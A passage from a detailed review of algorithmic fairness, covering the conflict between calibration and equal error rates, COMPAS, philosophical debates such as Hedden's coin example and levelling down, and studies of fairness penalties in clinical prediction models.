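FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

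If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their FPRs must be proportional to their odds of illness. In the cohort, that makes the FPR 3.9 times as high in group B as in group A. With a PPV of 50% and a TPR of 0.80 in both groups, the model flags 80 ill and 80 well patients in group A, and 240 ill and 240 well patients in group B. The FPR is then 8.9% in group A and 34.3% in group B.

Equalising the error rates instead leaves the PPVs unequal. The randomised correction described earlier gives both groups an FPR of 0.156 and a TPR of 0.625, but the PPV is then 31% in group A and 63% in group B. Before the correction, the PPVs were 40% and 63%, so a flag in group A is now less reliable. Whatever the shared error rates are, the odds that a flagged patient is ill are 3.9 times as high in group B as in group A.

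The same arithmetic accounts for much of the FPR gap in the COMPAS data. With base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, equal PPVs and equal TPRs would make the FPR for black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9.

Chouldechova's result allows an exception that the theorem about scores does not. A model that produces no false positives has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in every group, even if it finds only half the ill patients in each. In the cohort, though, 5% of unflagged patients in group A would be ill, compared with 18% in group B. Making those two rates equal as well would require perfect prediction.

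Calibration doesn't ensure equal PPVs, as Chouldechova points out. Suppose a hospital flags everyone with a risk of at least 20%, and the flagged patients mostly score about 0.3 in group A and 0.6 in group B. The PPVs will be around 30% and 60%, even though patients who score 0.3 have the same risk in both groups.

The identity also shows how PPV changes when an illness becomes more common. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) notes that equalised odds continues to hold when base rates change, while equal PPVs can become unequal. If the base rate in group A doubled to 20% and the corrected model kept its error rates, the group's PPV would rise from 31% to 50%. This assumes that the new cases look like the old ones in the records. Milder new cases, for instance, would probably change the TPR too.

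### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of equalised odds a calibrated score can keep. They measure errors by average scores: false positives by the average score of well people (y), and false negatives by one minus the average score of ill people (1 − x). For a calibrated score the equation from the proof becomes

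y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

On a plot of the two errors, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line. One end is the perfect score, where both errors are zero, and the other is a score that gives everyone the group's base rate. Lines for different base rates have different slopes and meet only at the perfect score. Two groups can still match on one of the errors, or on a single weighted sum of the two, at different points on their lines.

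A calibrated score's false-positive and false-negative errors shrink together as the score gets closer to perfect. If engineers can't improve the score for the group with the higher error, they can match that error across groups only by making the other group's score worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information about a random share of the better-served group, giving those people the group's base rate as their score. The scores stay calibrated because if 30% of the group is ill, about 30% of the people randomly given a score of 0.3 are ill too.

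Matching the average scores of the cohort's ill patients means withholding the scores of three quarters of group B:

0.25 × 0.58 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.37

A patient in group B with a score of 0.95 would then have a 75% chance of getting a reported risk of 30%. The average score of well patients in group B would rise from 0.18 to 0.27, widening the gap with group A's 0.07 from 0.11 to 0.20 without benefiting anyone in group A.

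It is impossible to match the average scores of well patients instead, because that average is 0.18 in group B, and withholding every score in group A would raise the average there only to 0.10.

Pleiss and colleagues met each of these situations in real data:

- When they predicted income, they could match false negatives between women and men, but the gap in false positives grew.
- When they predicted heart conditions in middle-aged and older adults, they counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive. The groups' weighted totals were nearly equal from the start, so matching them cost little.
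- With the COMPAS scores, no calibrated solution could match false positives between black and white defendants. White defendants would have needed scores less informative than their base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues also showed that no other calibrated method can do better for the group as a whole, because only one point on the group's line has the required error. Another method might spread the loss more evenly than withholding scores at random, but it couldn't reduce the total. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that the people who lose their scores are chosen by chance, not because the model was least certain about them. It adds that no group would prefer the result. Pleiss and colleagues were uneasy about the method too. They suggested that it may be better to choose one of the two goals, and that in the COMPAS case the most meaningful improvement would come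 from improving how the model scores black defendants.

### How close a score can come

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and a hospital might accept small gaps instead. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate versions of their conditions can hold together only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem does not establish how near is near enough, but the equation for calibrated scores can be used to calculate this for particular cases.

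If the cohort's score must stay calibrated and both gaps in average score must be at most 0.05, ill patients need an average score of at least 0.775 in group A and 0.825 in group B, far above the actual 0.37 and 0.58. The conflict is therefore severe for this cohort, but it would be negligible if the base rates were as close as 10% and 12%. Ill patients could then have an average score of 0.37 in both groups, and the averages for well patients would be 0.070 and 0.086.

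A more general formula comes from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. It applies to any score that is calibrated across all patients together:

weighted gaps in average score + weighted miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × (group B's share of the ill − group B's share of the well)

The weights are larger where there are more patients and the groups are more evenly mixed. Group B makes up 75% of the cohort's ill patients and 44% of its well patients, so the last factor is 0.3125. Before the penalty, the mean squared error is 0.0945 and the right side is 0.0295, all of it from gaps in average score because the score is calibrated in each group. If the penalised score in the earlier example is calibrated overall, its mean squared error is 0.100 and the right side is 0.0313, all of it from miscalibration. In that case, the penalty has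 replaced one kind of unfairness with the other and increased the total by about 6%.

Elzayn and Goldin report a similar pattern on benchmark data. Many fairness methods largely swapped one violation for another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to raise the total violation. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score leaves less unfairness to distribute. This holds for the total, but the total is a signed sum, so a model can treat some patients badly and still have a small total because violations in opposite directions cancel out.

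Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) give the most optimistic reading of the theorems in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They counted the combinations of error rates and PPVs that are arithmetically possible for two groups, in steps of one percentage point and over many pairs of base rates. Requiring exact equality left 3,640 combinations, nearly all useless in practice because they need equal base rates. Allowing differences of up to ten points left 199,314. They found plenty of combinations with a five-point margin when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

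In the cohort, a large disparity can fit within such a margin. Suppose a model flags 60 ill and 18 well patients in group A, and 165 ill and 49 well patients in group B. The PPV is 77% in both groups, the TPRs are 60% and 55%, and the FPRs are 2% and 7%. Every difference is within five points, yet a well patient in group B is three and a half times as likely to get a false alarm as a well patient in group A. The model would also have to be far better than the original, which has an FPR of 10% in group A at the same TPR.

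Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that nearly satisfied all three standards, while fixing the share of wrong flags at 30%. For predicting employment across four racial groups, with base rates between 42% and 50%, such a selection existed no matter how many people they flagged. For diabetes, with base rates of 90% among women and 45% among men, it existed only if they flagged between 5% and 10% of people. For results in a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates of 27% in rural areas and 9% in urban ones are close to the cohort's, no such selection existed.

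The search used people's true outcomes to decide whom to select, so a successful search shows that a suitable set of people exists. A model, however, has to find them from their records. A failed search, as with the German exam, is more informative, because no model could succeed under the same conditions.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' records differ at all, a model that passes any finite list of group comparisons will fail some other comparison, even when base rates are equal. Their standard is very broad because it counts any difference between the distributions as a potential failure, and many of those differences would not matter to any patient. The result is a reason to choose comparisons that suit the model's use rather than run as many as possible.

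### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

Under the theorems, a single output cannot meet both standards, but a hospital can apply calibration to the score and equalised odds to the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when this is possible with one threshold for everybody. In every group, the share of flagged people who are ill must be at least the threshold, and the share of unflagged people who are ill must be below it.

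The cohort's corrected decisions meet this condition for any threshold above 16% and up to 30.8%. A simple version of the score has two values in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for flagged patients | 0.308 | 0.632 |
| Score for unflagged patients | 0.047 | 0.160 |

Each score equals the share of those patients who are ill, so the score is calibrated within groups. A threshold of 20% flags the same patients as the correction, so the error rates are equal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the average scores of ill patients still differ between groups.

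However, the PPVs remain as unequal as before, and the scores are less informative than the originals because they incorporate the correction's random choices. The equality also depends on the threshold. A doctor who used a 10% threshold would flag every patient in group B, ill or well, while the flags in group A stayed the same. Reich and Vijaykumar can protect against small changes in the threshold by keeping scores out of a range around it, but this makes the scores even less accurate and the conditions harder to meet.

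Their full method looks for the most accurate score that meets both requirements, and the score can take many more than two values. On the COMPAS data, with a threshold of 54%, it removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated for black and white defendants. They also tested it on survey data about paying rent, mortgages and bills, where they required equal TPRs for people with more and less education. The TPRs went from 0.795 and 0.661 to 0.727 in both groups, and a hypothetical lender's loss rose by about 3%. Post-processing for equal opportunity alone produced the same loss, so also requiring calibration did not increase it further. However, the method needs informative data, and the survey had more than 1,800 features.

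A hospital could also give priority to making a flag mean the same thing in both groups. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) require the share of ill people to be the same in both groups among flagged patients, and also among unflagged ones. Among the decisions that meet this requirement, they look for those closest to equalised odds. Their method uses calibrated scores and may randomise. In their tests, the resulting decisions often performed nearly as well as the best decisions under the equal-shares requirement alone.

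If the rule can use only the cohort's yes-or-no decisions, the outcome is very poor. The highest PPV that both groups can reach is 40%, and the lowest shared rate of illness among unflagged patients is 9.7%. Since 10% of group A is ill, the rule can flag only about 11 patients there, but it has to flag 670 in group B. The TPR is 4% in group A and 89% in group B. A detailed risk score would allow more options, but any rule of this kind has to keep the rate of illness among unflagged patients in group B below group A's base rate.

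*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people choose whether to comply with a rule, an authority can first equalise error rates by post-processing and then adjust the fines or rewards until both groups comply at the same rate. Error rates and PPVs can then both be equal across the groups, but the same decision may carry a larger fine in one group than in the other. The approach might suit tax enforcement, but it would be of little use in a hospital, because patients mostly don't choose whether to be ill.

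## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

When base rates differ, a hospital with an imperfect model has to give up either calibration or equal error rates, and the theorems don't settle which. If unequal error rates wrong nobody, the hospital can keep its calibrated scores with a clear conscience. The case for thinking that they do wrong someone rests on three premises:

1. People with the same true outcome have the same claim to a correct decision.
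2. A wrong decision is a burden on the person it concerns.
3. Membership of a protected group should not change anyone's chance of bearing that burden.

By this argument, the cohort's original model is unfair, because it misses 40% of ill patients in group A and 20% in group B. The concern with groups needs a separate justification, and the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes it from an individual's possible reasons for objecting to a decision.

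*Fair equality of chances* sets out a more general principle, under which people who are equal in some morally relevant feature must have the same expectation of a benefit, whatever their group. If the feature is the true outcome and the benefit is the decision, the principle amounts to equalised odds. Swapping the two gives equal predictive values, which is Northpointe's standard. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could therefore accept the principle and still disagree about which feature gives people an equal claim.

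### One threshold for everyone

A hypothetical new model gives every patient in the cohort their true risk, meaning the share of people with the same record who are ill. Each patient's risk is either 5% or 55%, and the hospital flags anyone above 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 55% risk (all flagged) | 100, of whom 55 are ill | 500, of whom 275 are ill |
| Patients with a 5% risk (none flagged) | 900, of whom 45 are ill | 500, of whom 25 are ill |
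| TPR | 55% | 92% |
| FPR | 5% | 32% |
| PPV | 55% | 55% |

Patients with the same estimated risk get the same decision in both groups, and the estimates are exactly right. Yet the hospital misses 45% of ill patients in group A and 8% in group B, and well patients in group B are more than six times as likely to get a false alarm. The error rates differ because risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Nearly half of group A's ill patients come from its large low-risk majority, where nothing in the records distinguishes them from well patients.

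Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that gaps in error rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group and reveal little about the quality of the decisions. They call this problem infra-marginality. Common legal and economic ideas of discrimination concern decisions at the margin, that is, whether the least risky person flagged is equally risky in each group. Error rates also depend on everyone far from the threshold. A group may therefore have a higher false positive rate because it faces a lower threshold, or only because more of its members are at high risk.

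Equalising the error rates in the example would mean treating some people against the evidence. If a missed case counts as much as four false alarms, the best correction flags about 162 of group A's low-risk patients at random and removes the flags from about 156 high-risk patients in group B. Only eight of the 162 are ill, compared with 86 of the 156.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar pattern in the Broward County data, where the rearrest rate for violent offences was 21% among black defendants and 12% among white ones. They assumed society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. The best way to equalise the false positive rates under this trade-off is to detain white defendants above a risk of 17% and black defendants above 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but then describes white defendants as facing the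 stricter rule.) This would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a black defendant with a 30% risk. If most violence happens within communities, black communities would also bear much of the extra crime, so both groups could be better off without the constraint.

That conclusion depends on risk estimates derived from arrest records and on the assumption that a given error is equally harmful for every defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention might do more harm to black defendants, which could justify a separate threshold. But there is no reason to expect a threshold based on that harm to equalise the error rates.

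### What a decision maker can know

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness altogether. The decision maker knows only each person's risk. A hospital cannot tell apart two patients with a 55% risk, even if one is ill and the other is well, so it can hardly owe them different decisions. A teacher marking exam papers, by contrast, can see the quality of the answers. If the teacher fails more good papers from one class than from another, the teacher has misread them, whereas the hospital has made no such mistake.

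This objection seems stronger for individual decisions than for policies. A hospital that has tested its model can't tell which ill patients it will miss, but it knows it will miss 45% of them in one group and 8% in the other, and it chooses the rule that produces this difference.

The kind of outcome matters too. A patient is already ill or well when the doctor sees them, and an ill patient plausibly has a claim to treatment whether or not anyone has detected the illness. COMPAS predicts arrests that haven't happened, and it's harder to see how a defendant could already have a claim based on what they will do over the next two years. Even in medicine, the claim competes with the claims of other patients who are more likely to be ill.

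Long also argues that people in the group with the higher FPR have no reason to prefer being judged as members of the other group. With one threshold on true risk, a patient in group B with a 55% risk would be flagged in either group. Economists call a rule envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's treatment. But Patty and Penn (2023) show in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that freedom from envy and equal error rates match under certain conditions.

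Whether patients would prefer to be in the other group seems to depend on what they hold fixed when they imagine switching. A patient whose risk stays the same gains nothing by moving, but one who knows only that they are well would much rather be in group A, where the chance of a false alarm is 5% instead of 32%. Appealing to preferences therefore does little by itself to settle whether fairness requires equal error rates, because it already assumes that either risk or outcome is the right basis for comparison.

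### Which errors are burdens

In medicine, both kinds of error usually harm the patient, but in court a false negative benefits the defendant. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* raises this complication for the COMPAS debate. The score gave a low rating to 48% of the white defendants who were later rearrested, compared with 28% of the black ones. The white defendants have no grounds for complaint about this. Black defendants could object that they received the same leniency less often, but future victims would have a stronger complaint about the leniency itself. An argument from burdens therefore supports equal false positive rates in court much better than it supports equalised odds as a whole, which also requires equal false negative rates.

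Equal error rates don't guarantee equal burdens. A false alarm that leads to surgery is worse for a frail patient than for a robust one, so the same false positive rate does more harm in an older group, where more patients are frail. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) considers the utility of predicted outcomes when judging whether a fairness measure suits a particular case.

A group's FPR can also fall without its members being any better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors charging many more black people with low-level drug offences. A court would release most of these defendants before trial as low-risk. The extra cases arguably hurt the community, but they lower its FPR by adding people to the denominator. The same would happen in the original cohort if the hospital screened another 700 people in group B, all healthy and at too low a risk to be flagged. The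 group's FPR would drop from 20% to 10%, matching group A's, but the same 140 people would still get false alarms.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, presents a case in which a perfectly fair algorithm violates nearly every statistical criterion of fairness. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm reports the labelled chance as a risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other algorithm could be expected to do as well, and this one ignores which room each person is in.

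Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
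| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share who get heads among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Share who get tails among those predicted tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden considers 11 standards, and the algorithm meets only calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, which makes their flips harder to predict. Nobody in room B has suffered an injustice, so Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require any of the other ten standards. This goes further than the impossibility theorems, which don't rule out meeting every standard when base rates are equal.

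Hedden doesn't claim that rooms are like races. Race is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features a model uses, while a room has no effect on anyone's coin. But one counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute a claim that fairness always requires something. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness in a real algorithm.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the example involves an unusual kind of prediction. Each label describes one person's own coin, whose chance of heads anyone could measure by tossing it repeatedly. A hospital can't rerun a patient's life, so it has to rely on what happened to similar people. Viganò and colleagues compare pricing car insurance on the driver's own record with pricing it on the records of similar people. They argue that judging someone from other people's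 data is wrong unless something justifies it, because it doesn't treat the person as an individual.

The benefits of prediction could be that justification, though perhaps only if the harm from errors falls proportionately on different groups. Viganò and colleagues suggest that equalised odds might make the harm proportionate, but they don't claim to know which standard does so.

Their reply keeps equalised odds as an option but gives little positive reason to adopt it. The demand to treat people as individuals is controversial, and some philosophers deny that statistical judgements about people are wrong at all. Equal error rates also do not make a prediction more individual. The randomised correction ignores some patients' records and decides their cases by chance.

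A more promising reply, I think, would start from the random sorting. -

In Hedden's case, being in room B didn't give anyone a coin that was hard to predict, but in a hospital, belonging to a group may be why a patient's illness is hard to detect, for instance if researchers developed the blood tests on other people. Hedden extends the case to real behaviour such as reoffending, but still sorts people into the rooms at random. The case therefore shows that unequal error rates can be fair, but not whether they are fair when group membership explains them.

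The coin case doesn't count against calibration, but calibration has difficulties too. Hedden considers coins without labels, where everyone's coin has a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. To be calibrated, the algorithm must then judge people entirely by their room. Hedden regards this as a possible dilemma, but would rather allow the use of group membership than give up calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary decisions such as hiring unfairly biased, and finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

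### Error rates as evidence

Unequal error rates could be a useful warning sign even if they aren't unfair in themselves. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, asks whether equally accurate scores or equal error rates should take priority. According to Hedden, Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate as potential evidence of unfairness. The idea is that a fair decision maker strikes the same balance between the two errors for everyone. With COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white ones, as if the score had been designed to be more cautious about black defendants than white ones.

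But a single threshold on true risk can also produce very different ratios. Hedden's rooms have ratios of 3 and 1, and groups A and B in the example with two levels of risk have ratios of 0.11 and 3.9. An investigator who finds such a difference still has to check whether the groups faced different thresholds.

Error rates can expose discrimination that calibration misses. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away black applicants and bases its risk estimates only on postcodes, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white people in the same area default equally often, a given score corresponds to the same default rate for both groups. The bank can still refuse nearly all the black applicants who would have repaid, because they live in areas with high default rates. Comparing the refusal rates of black and white applicants who would have repaid would reveal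 the gap, if those applicants could be identified.

But a higher FPR doesn't show that a model has worse information about a group. In the Broward County data on violent crime, the AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, even though black defendants had a much higher FPR. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately discarded information about black defendants, that group's FPR fell. The two groups' FPRs matched only when the AUC for black defendants was down to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

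Equalised odds is harder to satisfy by discarding information than equal false positive rates (FPRs) alone, because it also requires equal true positive rates (TPRs). A calibrated score with an AUC of 0.57 can't have a TPR more than 14 percentage points above its FPR at any threshold, so comparing both rates across groups would probably reveal that information had been discarded.

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, proposes comparing error rates between matched groups. Matching is a statistical method that compares people from different groups who have similar characteristics. In the example with two levels of risk, matching 100 high-risk and 500 low-risk patients from each group would give both matched groups a TPR of 69%, an FPR of 9% and a PPV of 55%. Beigang argues that modifying equalised odds and equal PPV in this way resolves the conflict between them. Honenberger,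 Ola and colleagues, in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, describe the claim more cautiously, as a reduction in the trade-off.

A matched comparison can miss unfairness, depending on which characteristics the investigator matches. Matching patients on risk sets aside the question of why group B has five times as many high-risk patients. Matching loan applicants on wealth would hide any unfairness that works through wealth.

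Another approach is to weaken calibration. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) define a weaker standard called Spanning that is compatible with equalised odds. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved that another weaker standard, base rate tracking, is incompatible with it.

Some injustices don't show up in error rates. In the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), Ben Eidelson points out that certain objections become stronger as predictions become more accurate. If a society distributes merit unjustly, a procedure that identifies merit perfectly will satisfy equalised odds and still pass the injustice on. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan discuss a stronger ideal of equal opportunity, which also requires that people have had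 a sufficient chance to develop the qualifications for a position.

### Two situations with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that seem morally different but that no test based only on scores, outcomes and groups can tell apart. Lending can illustrate both. Two groups of equal size are coded A = 1 and A = −1. The outcome Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for those who default. In the first group 88% repay, and in the second 12% do.

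In one situation, the lender knows each applicant's group and has a financial record that depends only on whether the person will repay:

record = Y + random noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score is

score = record + A

Two applicants with identical records therefore get scores two points apart because of their groups, which looks like profiling. A lender who uses only the record satisfies equalised odds.

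In the other situation, the lender knows each applicant's wealth, and the chance of repaying depends on nothing else:

chance of repaying = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × wealth))

One group is richer on average. The most accurate score is simply wealth, and adding the group label wouldn't improve it. But wealth alone violates equalised odds. To satisfy the standard, the lender has to use

score = wealth − A

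This takes a point from everyone in the richer group and gives a point to everyone in the poorer one.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that all the statistics match. If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, the results are the same in both situations:

| | Group with A = 1 | Group with A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score: TPR, FPR | 98%, 50% | 50%, 2% |
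| Equalised odds score: TPR, FPR | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% |

Accuracy is 92% with the first score and 84% with the second. These figures are the same whether the lender is profiling applicants or looking only at their wealth, so anyone who uses them to judge the most accurate score unfair must judge it unfair in both cases. Tests of calibration have the same limitation. Even seeing the lender's data doesn't help much without knowing what the features mean and what causes what.

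The correction also means something different in each case, since one lender stops using group membership while the other starts. Hardt and colleagues compare the adjustment for wealth to affirmative action and consider it reasonable because of the incentive it gives the lender. People who regard wealth as a legitimate basis for lending might call it discrimination against the richer group, while those who think the difference in wealth is unjust might welcome it.

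### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, making better-off people worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody. For example, blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people. Many people find it absurd to say that this would be better in any way.

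Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that methods for enforcing equality between groups often work by making a model perform worse for the groups it serves well. The calibrated method described earlier does this by withholding accurate scores from three quarters of group B's patients.

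An egalitarian can answer that equality is one value among several, so levelling down would be better in one respect but much worse overall. This defence is reasonable, but it makes equal error rates one consideration to weigh against others. A hospital that accepted it could not treat equalised odds as a strict requirement.

Egalitarians can also point to the difference between natural misfortune and treatment by an institution. If a court fined only one group for speeding, members of that group would have a complaint even if the court could remedy it only by fining everyone else too. The comparison fits a hospital that neglected group A when it collected data. It is less convincing if the hospital made the same effort for both groups and the illness is harder to detect in one of them.

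The most practical reply is the incentive argument from earlier, that equalised odds makes poor predictions for one group costly to the lender. Hardt and colleagues add that this cost isn't proportional to the group's size, so poor predictions for 1% of people can reduce accuracy for the other 99%. Ideally, the prospect of levelling down leads the lender to improve its predictions for the worse-predicted group, so that no levelling down is needed.

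Corbett-Davies and Goel object that better data may not close the gap, since groups with different base rates will generally have different FPRs even when the predictions are good. That is a serious problem for a rule that requires equal FPRs at a single threshold. It matters less for equalised odds with separate thresholds, where the lowest ROC curve sets the limit and better information can raise that curve. But if that improvement doesn't happen, patients in the better-served group bear much of the harm.

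Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell favour minimum standards of performance for every group, which could provide a similar incentive without levelling down. With a minimum TPR of 75%, for example, the hospital would have to find 15 more of the ill patients in group A of the original cohort, but could leave its decisions for group B unchanged. It could improve the model, or lower group A's threshold and accept more false alarms there. The remaining five-point gap in TPR would violate equalised odds.

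## Penalised models trained on hospital and primary care records

Studies of fairness penalties on several large collections of medical records conflict on whether the penalties help the worse-served group or only harm the other. In the broadest comparison, penalties made predictions worse for almost every group. Later studies of COVID-19 and kidney failure report narrower gaps between groups with little or no loss of predictive performance, but some of those findings are based on very few patients.

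### Readmission, death and long hospital stays

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks on three collections of US records.

| Records | Patients | Outcomes | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
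| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III, intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive care for over three days, intensive care for over seven days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

Pairing every outcome with every attribute gives 25 combinations. For each, they tried six penalties, two each for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. One of each pair uses squared differences in mean score, and the other compares whole distributions by maximum mean discrepancy. They trained models with each penalty at ten weights between 0.001 and 10.

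Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model ranked patients by risk much more accurately in some groups than in others. The AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white, 0.77 for Hispanic and 0.78 for Asian patients. Calibration differed far less, with the model overestimating risk by an average of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the group.

The AUC for Black patients is uncertain because the test set, a random tenth of the data, probably included only about 45 Black patients who returned to hospital within 30 days. A standard 95% confidence interval for this AUC would run from about 0.57 to 0.75. The published standard deviations reflect differences between ten trained models, not this sampling error.

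When Pfohl and colleagues increased the weight of an equalised-odds or equal-opportunity penalty, performance fell, with few exceptions, in every group, including those for which the model already performed worst. Calibration within groups generally worsened too.

Equalised odds made some loss of calibration unavoidable because base rates differed between groups. At Stanford, for example, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89.

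At least part of the fall in AUC probably came from the training method. The networks had access to race, sex and age, so in principle they could have satisfied equal opportunity by rescaling each group's scores until readmitted patients had the same distribution of scores in every group. Rescaling doesn't change the order of patients within a group, so it leaves the group's AUC unchanged. Even equalised odds need not lower the AUC of a group whose ROC curve is lowest throughout.

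Pfohl and colleagues warn that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that training with explicit constraints might reach the same gaps with less loss of performance. They also kept the learning rate and network size that worked best without a penalty, which may not suit penalised training.

Small batches could also have contributed. The readmission model trained on 512 patients at a time. If batches were sampled at random, an average batch contained about 13 readmitted women and 13 readmitted men, but only one readmitted Black patient, and about 30% of batches contained no readmitted Black patients. Gaps estimated from so few patients are noisy, and, as explained earlier, squeezing everyone's scores together reduces a penalty on noisy gaps. But small batches can't be the whole explanation, because performance also fell when the groups were women and men.

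In one case, a penalty increased the gap it was meant to reduce. Pfohl and colleagues measured gaps with the earth mover's distance, the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. At the highest weight, an equal-opportunity penalty for sex raised the total distance for the Stanford readmission model from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Both numbers are small because few patients return within 30 days and most scores are low. The increase may be due to a difference in scale. The penalty compared the logarithms of the scores, so a difference between 1% and 2% counted as much as one between 20% and 40%, whereas the distance was calculated from the scores themselves. Training can narrow a gap on the logarithmic scale while widening it on the original scale.

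Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. At a weight of 3.6, one raised the readmission model's AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. With age as the protected attribute, an equal-opportunity penalty also cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.041 to 0.001, but the AUC dropped sharply at every age. A model that gave nearly everyone the same score would produce both results.

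These experiments did not involve treatment thresholds, so they don't show how many more patients a hospital would miss. Pfohl later studied that problem with models for prescribing statins. The 2020 paper recommends using fairness measures to monitor a clinical model only if developers can relate them to the effects of the treatment the model triggers. It adds that the right decision may sometimes be not to use a model.

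### COVID-19 screening in English hospitals

Adversarial training had much milder effects in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023). The paper's neural network used blood tests and vital signs to screen patients for COVID-19 on arrival at an emergency department. The training data came from Oxford and included 701 infected patients from the first wave. The uninfected patients had all attended before the pandemic, so none of them had an undetected infection.

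The adversary's task was to predict each patient's ethnicity. Yang and colleagues added the network's loss divided by the adversary's loss to the usual adversarial objective. This term is large when the adversary predicts ethnicity well and shrinks as its predictions get worse, which helps guide early training.

They tested the model on 72,223 later patients, 4,600 of them infected, at four NHS trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals in England). They set the threshold for a TPR of about 0.90. To compare more than two groups, they calculated the standard deviations of the TPR and FPR across seven ethnic categories, including "not stated".

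| Trust | Infected patients | Spread of TPR, before and after | Spread of FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 0.039, 0.022 | 0.057, 0.054 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 0.049, 0.048 | 0.036, 0.036 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 0.099, 0.098 | 0.051, 0.039 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 0.096, 0.095 | 0.104, 0.097 |

The spread of TPR fell by over 40% at Oxford, where the training data came from, and by about 0.001 at the other three trusts. The AUC rose very slightly at Oxford, stayed the same at Bedfordshire and fell by between 0.003 and 0.010 at the other two.

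Even the Oxford result is uncertain, because the standard deviation gives each ethnic category equal weight. The test data included 17,387 white patients and 51 Chinese patients. If Chinese patients had the average infection rate, four or five of them had COVID-19, and detecting one more would raise the group's TPR by at least 20 percentage points. That could change the spread by about 0.07, over four times the improvement at Oxford. The published spreads have no confidence intervals.

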